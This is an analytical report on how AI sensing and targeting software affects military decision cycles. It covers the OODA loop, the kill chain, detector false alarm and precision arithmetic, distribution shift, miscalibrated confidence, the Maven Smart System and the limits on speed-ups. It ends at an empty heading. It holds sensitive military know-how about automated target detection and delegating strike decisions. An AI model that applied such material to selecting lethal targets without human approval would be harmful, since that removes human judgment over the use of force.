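# Machine sensing and speed in military decision cycles: the evidence, the limits and the case for delegation

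## The military decision cycle and what it means to be faster

A military decision cycle is the sequence of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting that a commander, crew or weapon repeats in war. Armed forces have long wanted their cycles to run faster than the enemy's, and much of their current interest in artificial intelligence (AI) arises because they expect machines to monitor more sensors than people can and react sooner. But the value of saving time depends on the cycle, and military cycles differ in length by a factor of a thousand or more.

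On 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, the air base in Qatar that houses the forward headquarters of US Central Command (CENTCOM). Most people had already left, but about 44 American soldiers stayed with two batteries of Patriot interceptor missiles, under the tactical direction of a lieutenant aged 25 or 26. General Dan Caine said in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025) that they had about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail". American and Qatari Patriots defeated the attack without casualties among either country's personnel, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025), though Caine acknowledged reports that something got through.

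The staff of a Marine expeditionary unit aims to plan a crisis mission and begin it within six hours, using a rapid planning drill described in *15th MEU Conducts Rapid Response Planning Process Primer* (Twaddell, 2025). The U.S. Marine Corps' *First to Fight* breaks this process down by hour. The warning order arrives in the first hour, commanders review intelligence and sketch possible plans in the second, and detailed planning fills the third. The unit's commander approves a plan in the fourth, Marines load their gear in the fifth, and the first aircraft and landing craft leave in the sixth. Air planners generally begin detailed planning for a day's operations 72 hours beforehand, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*.

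Saving ten seconds cuts the Patriot crew's time by 8 per cent and the Marines' by less than 0.05 per cent. The crew's short cycle was also part of longer ones. American commanders had picked up warnings of the attack that morning, cleared most of the base and later ordered the batteries to face north. In the hours before missiles appeared, others had settled much of what the lieutenant would otherwise have had to work out in seconds.

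### The OODA loop and the kill chain

The best-known description of the cycle comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who flew fighters in the Korean War. He called it the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. A pilot sees a shape against the cloud (observe), recognises an enemy fighter that has lost speed in a turn (orient), chooses to cut inside the turn (decide) and pulls the stick (act). The pilot then observes the enemy's response, and the loop begins again.

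Orientation is the least obvious of these stages and, for Boyd, the most important. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a set of briefing slides published two decades after Boyd's death, defines it as the images and impressions of the world that a person forms from heritage, culture, previous experience and unfolding circumstances. A decision is then a kind of hypothesis, which the action tests. Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, points out that Boyd never drew the popular diagram of four arrows in a circle. In Boyd's 1995 sketch, arrows run from orientation directly to both observation and action. On this account, a practised pilot may act without stopping to decide, and will tend to look where experience has taught pilots to look.

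The kill chain is a narrower idea that covers the process from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps.

- *Find*: sensors detect something that may be a target.
- *Fix*: further sensing confirms what it is and locates it precisely enough to strike.
- *Track*: sensors hold it in view. If they lose it, the staff must fix it again and perhaps find it again.
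- *Target*: the staff choose an effect and a weapon, estimate collateral damage, check the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, and obtain approval.
- *Engage*: someone confirms that the target is hostile and orders the weapon's operator to attack.
- *Assess*: sensors return to see whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it.

Several of these steps involve identification, which the doctrine divides into levels. The lowest level separates friend, foe and neutral, the next establishes the type of vehicle or aircraft, and the highest, when it can be reached, concerns intent. The target step can take the longest because it has the most requirements, but staff can often work on it while other steps are still under way.

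The phrase grew out of a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface (*Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000). A goal of striking newly found targets in under ten minutes soon followed. Benitez (2017) recalls in *It's About Time* that people joked at the time that anyone who managed this had to be crazy.

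Benitez also gives the times for one strike from the Iraq war. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, Saddam Hussein was supposedly in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Controllers re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2.48, and by 3 there was a large crater. The bomber accounted for only 12 minutes of that hour, so a faster aircraft would have helped very little. Flight time matters more over longer distances. Benitez allows 20 minutes for a cruise missile at the speed of sound to cover 200 miles, and software cannot shorten that. The strike won praise as medal-worthy, but it did not kill Saddam, whom American troops captured that December.

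### Four separate advantages

Discussions of "machine advantage" tend to conflate four things that the Baghdad strike shows to be distinct. Wider sensing means watching more places, or more kinds of signal, at once. Lower latency means less time from the start of one decision to its end. Higher throughput means more decisions completed in a given period. Greater accuracy means that more of those decisions are right. In targeting, errors include both missing real targets and flagging harmless objects.

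Latency and throughput are easy to confuse. Doubling the number of analysts doubles throughput but doesn't change latency, because each image still takes one analyst just as long.

A system can do better on some measures and worse on another, as an invented example shows. A drone camera covers a road that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, ten of them missile launchers. Five analysts, each spending 90 seconds on a vehicle, examine 200 an hour. A software detector spends one second on each vehicle and examines them all. Both recognise 90 per cent of the launchers they examine, but the analysts wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless vehicles and the detector 5 per cent.

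| In one hour | Five analysts | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles examined | 200 | 1,000 |
| Time per vehicle | 90 seconds | 1 second |
| Launchers found (average) | 1.8 | 9 |
| Harmless vehicles flagged | 2 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 15% |

The detector finds five times as many launchers, but a commander who struck everything it flagged would hit about 50 harmless vehicles an hour. Checking an hour's flags takes about 88 minutes of work, which two of the analysts can finish within the hour. If they stay as careful as before, and the harmless vehicles that fool the detector are no more likely than others to fool people, they will confirm about eight launchers an hour and let through one harmless vehicle every two hours. This is better than either the analysts or the software would do alone, but it loses the detector's latency advantage because every flag now waits at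 least a minute and a half for a person.

### What people can do quickly

People react faster than the debate sometimes implies. An adult takes roughly 0.2 to 0.25 seconds to press a button when a light comes on. Choosing among several lights and buttons takes longer, and the psychologist William Hick found in 1952 that the time *T* grows with the logarithm of the number of equally likely options *n*. The relationship is approximately *T* = *b* log₂(*n* + 1), where *b* came to about 0.15 seconds. By this formula, choosing among ten options takes a little over half a second.

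Half a second hardly matters in a 120-second window, but it matters a good deal when a missile is five seconds away, and it adds up if the operator has to respond hundreds of times. Hick's subjects, however, already knew what each light meant. Working out what is happening and what might be done about it takes much longer. According to ExecutiveGov, human participants in a US Air Force experiment called DASH took 19 minutes on average to draw up courses of action, while the competing AI tools took about a tenth of that time and scored higher on a separate measure of whether the plans were sound.

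People are worst at keeping watch when little happens. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test, which he published in 1948. Volunteers watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and reported the rare double steps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. Software does not tire in this way, and for sentry work, where the events that matter are rare, that may be more important than any difference in reaction time.

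### Boyd's claim and its critics

Boyd valued speed for its effect on the opponent's thinking. A force that works at a quicker tempo than its opponent, or gets inside the opponent's loop, becomes hard to predict. The opponent can no longer form an accurate picture of events and begins to over-react and under-react. For example, if gunners need ten minutes from sighting a unit to landing shells on the spot, they will sometimes hit a unit that moves every fifteen minutes but will always miss one that moves every eight, and each correction they make will respond to a situation that has already changed. Moving every four minutes would give the unit no further protection against those gunners.

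Boyd offers as evidence the German campaign of 1940, American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s in Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976. These are illustrations picked after the event, and none of them shows the effect of tempo separately from the effects of surprise, training or equipment. James Johnson, who is sympathetic to Boyd's idea, concedes in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that it does not easily meet social-science standards of validity and falsifiability, but defends it as a helpful analogy for how commanders think.

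Boyd did not think speed was enough. On one slide he warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and finally to chaos on one's own side. On another, from 1987, he complained that the institutional response to a run of command failures had been more sensors, more computers, better displays and more "fusion centers". He thought it was a mistake to treat hardware as the solution.

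Several writers on military AI think the field has repeated the mistake. Owen Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that talk of "outpacing" an adversary's loop assumes that the adversary thinks as we do. Daniels also argues that a force can rush through its own cycle so fast that it loses touch with the enemy's, when it would have done better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage, and doubts that a model of two pilots in a duel applies to a headquarters, where many loops run at different speeds and depend on one another. Johnson quotes Boyd making a similar point, that cycle times lengthen at higher levels of organisation and the fast rhythm below has to fit within the slower one above if the whole is to hold together.

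Michael Raska (2025) argues in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* that the advantage lies in shaping and disrupting the opponent's orientation, and that a force that hands its own orientation to opaque software exposes what an enemy most wants to attack. He quotes an unnamed defence specialist who said that militaries point their sensors according to what they have already analysed, and analyse according to what they believe they need to know. Adding sensors does not break that circle. The air war over Vietnam is a better historical example than most. Raska reports that the AIM-7 Sparrow, a radar-guided missile, succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time, and that the US Navy dramatically improved its results through Top Gun, a school of realistic combat training that it opened in 1969.

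These critics read Boyd correctly on orientation, but they say little about how much of his early material concerns speed. One slide's recipe for air combat includes "quick shoot fire control systems" and high-speed weapons. Speed matters a great deal to a fighter pilot or a Patriot crew. The critics' objection is stronger for longer decision cycles, where the question becomes what the other side is trying to do. It applies however good the software is, since a perfect planner can still act at the wrong moment. Johnson's broader thesis, that AI cannot reliably complement people in understanding the strategic environment, is more open to challenge, because it is a 2022 claim about what machine learning can do and better systems could overturn it. The DASH scores do not settle it, as they concern hypothetical battle-management problems and not strategy, but they are evidence against a general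 assumption that a faster plan must be worse.

### Who decides

A decision-support system gathers data and recommends targets or plans, but a person makes the decision. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, is an example. Such systems can also be used in the slow cycles. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees them as a chance to revisit the decades-old 72-hour timeline for planning air sorties. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A cruise missile that steers itself to set coordinates is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target.

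The same hardware can fall on either side of the line, depending on when it gets permission to strike. Benitez imagines a missile that is launched first and finds its target on the way. It might send back its evidence and wait for approval, or it might have approval from launch and complete the strike on its own.

The usual terms for the human role mark this difference. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it, as when a missile defence battery fires automatically while its crew watches. Requiring approval adds a person's thinking time to every action, while supervision adds no delay but gives the person only until the machine fires to step in. Five seconds is plenty of time to press a stop button but very little to judge whether to press it, and Mackworth's experiments suggest that after an hour of watching,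 the operator may not notice that there is anything to judge. If the operator fails to act, the weapon does not fire under the first arrangement but does under the second.

Delegation here means letting a machine's output take effect without a person approving that particular decision. Commanders have always delegated to one another, and the U.S. Air Force's rule is that authority to engage should go to whichever command post has the best information and can talk directly to the weapon's operators. If the same rule is applied to a machine, delegation depends on whether the machine has the better information about the target.

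## How machines find and identify targets, and how accurately

Whether a machine has better information about a target than a person does depends on how well it performs several steps. Sensors collect data, a detector marks places that may contain a target, a classifier names what is there, a tracker follows it as it moves, and fusion software combines the results from different sensors. Machines can process far more data than people can at each step, but their accuracy varies. In published tests, software has correctly named from less than 20 to 99 per cent of vehicles, and much of the difference comes from how closely the test images resemble the training images.

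### From sensor to labelled object

Drones mostly send video. Infrared cameras record heat instead of visible light, so they work in the dark, but a vehicle can disappear from the picture when it is the same temperature as the ground behind it. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud, but the image looks little like a photograph. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points, and the pattern changes with the radar's angle.

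Antennas also pick up radio and telephone traffic, which can reveal where a transmitter is and sometimes what its user is saying. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story based on techniques in real use, describes software that logs every phone entering an area around a disused community centre. No analyst could follow every phone in a town. The software intercepts and translates a text from one phone, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency procedure. The analyst on shift doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, so the analyst can't check the translation.

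Sensors have long collected more than analysts can examine. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's imagery alone would take about 31,000 analysts, and the company has launched more satellites since.

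Detection is the search for places in an image that may hold a target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite imagery for the American government. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, its director in 2025, compared the task in an interview with The Cipher Brief to an automated passport check. A traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view, while an object that NGA must identify from space fills about 0.02 per cent.

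A typical detector is a neural network that takes in a whole image and outputs a set of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. The operator sets the minimum score for a box to appear on the screen. Lowering this threshold catches more targets but also produces more false alarms. The network can process millions of images without the lapses of attention that Mackworth found in human watchers.

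Software can also compare a new image with older ones of the same place and flag whatever has changed. An analyst can do this for a familiar airfield, but not daily for every road and harbour in a region. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) names change detection and the long-term tracking of objects as the two functions in which machine vision has proved effective. Shelby Pierson, NGA's former director for analysis, argues that American agencies are adopting the technology too slowly.

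Classification follows detection and identifies the object. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the radar research, treats the two as separate stages because a system can be good at one and poor at the other. Classification is harder when the categories are finer. Knowing that something is a tank is often enough for an intelligence report, Pierson notes, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian tanks of similar shape. A classifier can compare an image with patterns from thousands of labelled examples in a fraction of a second, which no person can do. However, an ordinary classifier can only choose among the categories its developers gave it, so it can't flag a vehicle as unfamiliar the way a person can.

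Tracking software links the detections in one video frame to those in the next. It uses each object's speed and direction to estimate where the object should appear, then gives the nearest detection the same label. A tracker can follow hundreds of moving objects at once and record where each has been, while a person can follow only a handful. But its mistakes can last. If two lorries pass under the same trees and the software swaps their labels, it records every later position under the wrong lorry.

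Small attack drones use similar techniques to keep a target in view during the final approach. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the range at which Ukrainian drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions.

Fusion combines data from different sensors, at its simplest by putting everything on one map. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind Maven Smart System, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. US Central Command's version of the software drew on 179 data sources in 2024, far more than a person could watch side by side.

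A more ambitious kind of fusion checks one sensor's findings against another's. Radar may show the right shape, an infrared camera may show a warm engine, and an antenna may pick up a military radio, all at the same spot. Whitworth, a targeting specialist for almost 36 years, told The Cipher Brief that he always wants several overlapping sources to support an identification.

### Detection rate, false alarms and precision

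The *detection rate* is the share of real targets that a detector flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless objects that it wrongly flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right, and it matters most to someone deciding whether to act on a flag. Some papers, such as *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), report the opposites of the detection rate and precision, which are the false negative rate (the share of targets missed) and the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong). The false discovery rate is easy to mistake for the false alarm rate, but the two can differ greatly because one is a share of flags and the other is a share of harmless objects.

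The detector in the earlier road example has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If it examines 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them missile launchers, it flags 90 launchers and 495 of the 9,900 harmless vehicles. About 15 per cent of its 585 flags are right, as before, so its false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is about 85 per cent.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all observed objects that really are targets. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

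precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same detector gives very different results on roads with more or fewer launchers.

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Harmless vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

For nine in ten flags on the middle road to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Raising the detection rate alone would hardly help, because even if the detector found all 100 launchers, only 17 per cent of its flags would be correct.

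Most press reports use the word "accuracy", which can hide all of this. The detector on the middle road sorts 95 per cent of vehicles correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would sort 99 per cent correctly, because 99 per cent of the vehicles are harmless.

This arithmetic is also the best argument for sensor fusion. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates, and the system flags a vehicle only when both sensors identify it as a launcher. If their errors are independent, the system flags 81 launchers and about 25 harmless vehicles. Precision rises from 15 to 77 per cent, but the system misses nine more launchers. However, errors are often not independent. A fuel tanker of the right size with a hot engine may look like a launcher to both sensors, and an opponent can build decoys that do the same.

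### What militaries have measured

Project Maven sent its first detector to the Middle East in December 2017. Within about a week it could identify people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with roughly 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven had correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, adds that the training images came largely from deserts and that the success rate fell in other terrain. Air Force Times reported that the rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

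Snow and fog hamper people too, so the drop to 30 per cent doesn't show how far the software would trail an analyst looking at the same image. The percentages also leave out false alarms. Software that found 60 per cent of tanks would be very useful if it flagged almost nothing else, but not if it routinely mistook barns for tanks.

Newer American figures mostly concern speed. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that NGA now receives millions of detections a day and that the latency of Maven's models had improved by 80 per cent in a year. He called the models' speed the best measure of the year's progress. He had just said that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, which speed cannot measure. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that will "meet or exceed" human performance among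 the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no accuracy figures.

NGA has started to test models more formally. It had accredited two by May 2025, and ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process in which companies can have their models validated. Outsiders would learn much more from accreditation if NGA published the error rates too.

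According to Ukraine's defence ministry, its software detects 70 per cent of targets in real time in combat and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month (Janes, August 2026). Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, says detection can take as little as 2.2 seconds and the software works despite camouflage, fog, snow and low light.

The 70 per cent figure is hard to interpret because sources describe it differently. Janes gives it as the share of all targets detected, Digital State as the share of vehicles and equipment recognised and classified, and Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) as accuracy "for unique units". None of these descriptions includes a false alarm rate. A detection rate also requires a count of the targets that the software missed. In combat, that count has to come from people who review the same footage or learn of the vehicles some other way,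 so it leaves out any tank that nobody notices.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a lower figure than the ministry. He told Military Times, in an article that Air Force Times carried, that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. Both figures could be right if the ministry counts only the vehicles visible in its video and Matviyuk counts all the vehicles present.

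Published benchmarks give the missing details, though for different software. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. The researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO and several European defence firms and laboratories, had kept the footage private, so no developer could have trained on it. They scored each detector by average precision, which averages precision over all thresholds. To score high, a detector must find most targets while raising few false alarms.

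The best detector scored 29 per cent. On a stricter version of the measure, which requires each box to fit the object closely, no detector reached 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air. Large objects, those covering at least 96 by 96 pixels, were much easier to detect. Every unmodified detector scored at least 58 per cent on people of that size.

These scores somewhat understate how well the detectors would do in use. Some boxes lost credit for leaving out a tank's gun barrel, which would matter little to a soldier who only needed to know that a tank was there. The results also don't apply to Maven or the Ukrainian system, whose developers had large stocks of military images. They show how well detectors work when trained on civilian data, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such data isn't enough. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but they still needed military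 images.

An average can also hide wide variation. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose image model 289 pictures of vehicles from three online videos of the war in Ukraine. The model named the vehicle type correctly in 88 per cent of pictures from one video, 81 per cent from another and 45 per cent from the third. The researchers attribute the variation to video quality.

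### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Maven's developers encountered it repeatedly. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 per cent rate in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The software also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

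The US Air Force met the same problem in a test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. Developers had trained an experimental model on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test could not show which change made the model less accurate.

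*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) separated some of these causes using radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on vehicles parked on sandstone and bare soil correctly identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles in new images of those places, but 22.8 per cent in images from a factory, a city and a wood. Random guessing would get 2.5 per cent.

This is partly because the network had learned the ground as well as the vehicles. Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on what remained. It still identified the missing vehicle correctly 75.6 per cent of the time in the familiar places, and 6.9 per cent in the new ones. An older, widely used set of images of ten types of military vehicle has the same flaw. Networks score 99 per cent on it, and Shaya's network scored 73 per cent using only a 16-pixel-wide strip of ground around the edge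 of each image.

Blanking out most of the background instead, so that the network had to rely on the vehicle, raised the score in the new places from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, which recovered only a small part of what the network had lost. The visible square still contained some ground around each vehicle, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of the remaining loss comes from the background. Training on more radar images didn't solve the problem either. A model that other researchers had already trained on about 180,000 of them scored 16.8 per cent in the new places.

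Shaya then varied the viewing angle while keeping the number of training images constant. Networks trained at one angle were right 83 to 89 per cent of the time at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. A change of angle alone can therefore cause a drop about as steep as the one the Air Force saw.

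In one test, Shaya gave the network images at the test angle for most types of vehicle but withheld them for a few. With a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised those few types only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when it had no images at that angle for any type. It mostly mistook them for types it had images of at that angle. Military image libraries are likely to be uneven in the same way, since an army can photograph its own and captured vehicles from every side but may have only a few pictures of an enemy's newest launcher.

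The usual remedy is to collect images in the new conditions and retrain. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), from the team that built the radar benchmark Shaya used, reports finding no good method for handling changes of scene and angle. But retraining has become much quicker. Whitworth described an NGA system that lets troops build a detector in the field within hours or days instead of months.

Getting the images is harder. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled ones, according to the review of Manson's book. Pierson adds that secrecy rules often keep the relevant pictures from developers, and that the Pentagon's approval process freezes a model just as an enemy begins adapting to it. Ukraine has an advantage because the war supplies new footage every day. Its developers can draw on five million drone frames, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons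 on five million frames*.

### Confidence that does not match accuracy

Simpson was less worried by the Air Force model's low accuracy than by its 90 per cent confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that labels given with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten. An officer who relied on the Air Force model's confidence figure would have expected ten errors in every hundred labels but got about 75.

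Such errors follow from the way most classifiers work. The network scores each category it was trained on, and a formula converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, with no share reserved for "none of these". If an unfamiliar image matches one category much better than the rest, that category gets a high percentage even when the match is poor. Raising the threshold for showing a flag may not help, because wrong labels can have high percentages too.

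A detector's stated confidence can also be wrong when the images look exactly as they did in training, if the base rate has changed. Suppose developers test the launcher detector from the earlier example on a collection in which half the vehicles are launchers. About 95 per cent of its flags are right, so they attach 95 per cent confidence to each flag. If they then use the detector on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, only 15 per cent of its flags are right, even though its detection and false alarm rates are the same.

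Both problems can be partly corrected if people check a random sample of the system's flags in the place where it is working. They can then measure its local precision and adjust its confidence scores. The checks take labour and have to be repeated when the weather, the terrain or the enemy's equipment changes. Forces also need an agreed way to use the results, and Pierson reports that American forces have little doctrine on what to do with confidence scores.

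People can also be overconfident, but an analyst can say that a picture is too blurred to judge. An ordinary classifier will label it anyway, unless its developers have added a way to withhold a label.

### Coverage and accuracy

The case for using machines to cover more imagery is very strong. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that NGA's analysts got through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with the help of Maven's detectors. Even a mediocre detector can find more targets than a good analyst if it examines enough images. If Bloomberg's figures are treated as detection rates, analysts find 84 per cent of the targets in the images they examine, and software finds 60 per cent. Software that examines every image would then find more targets overall whenever analysts have time for less than about 71 per cent of the images. Maxar's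 figure of 85 years suggests that analysts often have time for only a small share.

Wider coverage brings more false alarms, since a detector that examines twice as many harmless vehicles will wrongly flag about twice as many. NGA receives millions of flags. If analysts spent ten seconds on each, checking one million would occupy about 350 people for an eight-hour day.

The public evidence does not show that machines have caught up with trained analysts in accuracy. The one direct comparison dates from 2024 and may well be out of date. A newer average accuracy figure would not settle the question either, because Shaya's experiments suggest that the same network could do very well on bare ground and fail in the next town. A commander therefore needs a detection rate and a false alarm rate for the local terrain, weather, sensor and viewing angle. Those rates may be good enough to act on quickly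 where targets stand in the open and look like the training images. Matviyuk considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives, when vehicles leave their camouflage, but his company still leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

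## How targeting software shortens the path from detection to strike

After a detector flags an object, people still have to confirm what it is, decide whether to attack it, choose a weapon and get approval. Passing information from one step to the next used to take up much of the time between detection and strike, and the Maven Smart System has removed a good deal of that delay. American officials also credit the software with the pace of the 2026 air campaign against Iran, but that claim is harder to support because the pace also depended on aircraft, munitions and years of earlier target research.

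### One target's path through Maven

Suppose a mobile missile launcher parks beside a road while a drone is filming. Maven takes in the drone's video, and a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around the launcher on an analyst's screen. The analyst can use the on-screen map to call up other data about the same spot, such as a radar image or an intercepted radio signal. The analyst then accepts or rejects the model's label.

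After a launcher is confirmed, staff filter out anything they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest by priority and assign each target to a unit that can fire on it (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). Maven helps with the assignment by showing friendly forces and civilian populations on the same map, while an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other units that could make the strike. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The software can also draft a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

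The request for approval goes up the chain of command inside the same program. If a commander agrees, the order goes to the firing unit, and the analyst watches the result on the drone's video. Analysts store their damage assessments in Maven, and Klare reports that Maven can turn them into a new target list within minutes. A request to strike a surviving launcher again could therefore reach a commander almost at once.

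Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix that its developers worked from a decision loop with people at six points (*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, 2026). Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Manson did this reporting in 2023 and 2024, so the division of labour may have changed since.

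### The delays it removes

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this work in "about eight or nine systems", with people "literally moving detections left and right". In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) put the number at "six, eight, ten". Some analysts had to consult printouts from terminals in different places. An officer who saw the launcher in one program might copy its coordinates into a second to find out which units were in range, then into a third to ask for approval. Each transfer risked a typing error and took time, during which the launcher could drive away.

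Probasco writes that Army artillery staffs had no easy access to satellite images without Maven, so they might never have learned of a launcher that only a satellite had detected.

Automatic transfer prevents copying errors, but it passes on any errors already in the data. Manson recalls a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which the device American troops were using to call in a missile ran out of battery. When it came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own. The missile hit the Americans, and a faster link to the aircraft would have delivered the wrong coordinates sooner.

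Strikes on buildings and airfields take longer to plan. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), one directorate turns a database of targets into a war plan, and another breaks the plan into orders for aircraft up to two days ahead. Staff have long used software in this process to estimate whether a weapon will destroy its target and how many civilians it might harm. The process was therefore already partly computerised before Maven was introduced, and the Pentagon has not published which stages Maven has shortened or by how much.

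One of the more specific published time savings is for warnings to aircrew. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

### The bottleneck rule

Making one step hundreds of times faster may do little for the whole cycle. Suppose a cycle takes time *T*, and software makes a share *p* of it *s* times faster. The rest still takes (1 − *p*)*T*, while the accelerated share takes *pT*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

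speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about the limits of parallel computers.

If identifying the target takes 16 minutes of a 60-minute cycle, software that does it 100 times faster cuts that step to about ten seconds. The other steps still take 44 minutes, so the whole cycle is only about 1.4 times faster, and it would not drop below that 44 minutes even if identification were instant.

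The 2003 strike on Baghdad had more room for improvement, since 48 of its 60 minutes passed before controllers re-routed the bomber. If software had done everything in those 48 minutes 100 times faster, the strike would have taken about twelve and a half minutes. But some of that time may have gone to judging the intelligence or to a commander's deliberation. If software could have sped up only half of those 48 minutes, the strike would have taken about 36 minutes.

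The warnings to aircrew come close to the ideal case because delivering the message used to take up nearly the whole cycle. If a crew needs one minute to turn away from a threat, a warning that arrives in two or three seconds cuts the total from roughly 26 minutes to just over one. Artillery already in range can also come close. Early in the war in Ukraine, American staff passed locations to Ukrainian forces. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that sometimes only seconds separated an American detection from the Ukrainian decision to send a weapon.

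In a much-quoted remark, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI tools can finish in seconds some work that once took hours or even days, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He was talking about processes inside the decision cycle, and a cruise missile still takes 20 minutes to fly 200 miles.

The slowest step in the process limits how many targets a force can strike in a day. If software can propose 5,000 targets a day, staff can approve 1,000 and aircraft can strike 400, the force can strike only 400. Doubling the number of proposals would give commanders more targets to choose from but wouldn't increase the number of strikes.

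### What language models add

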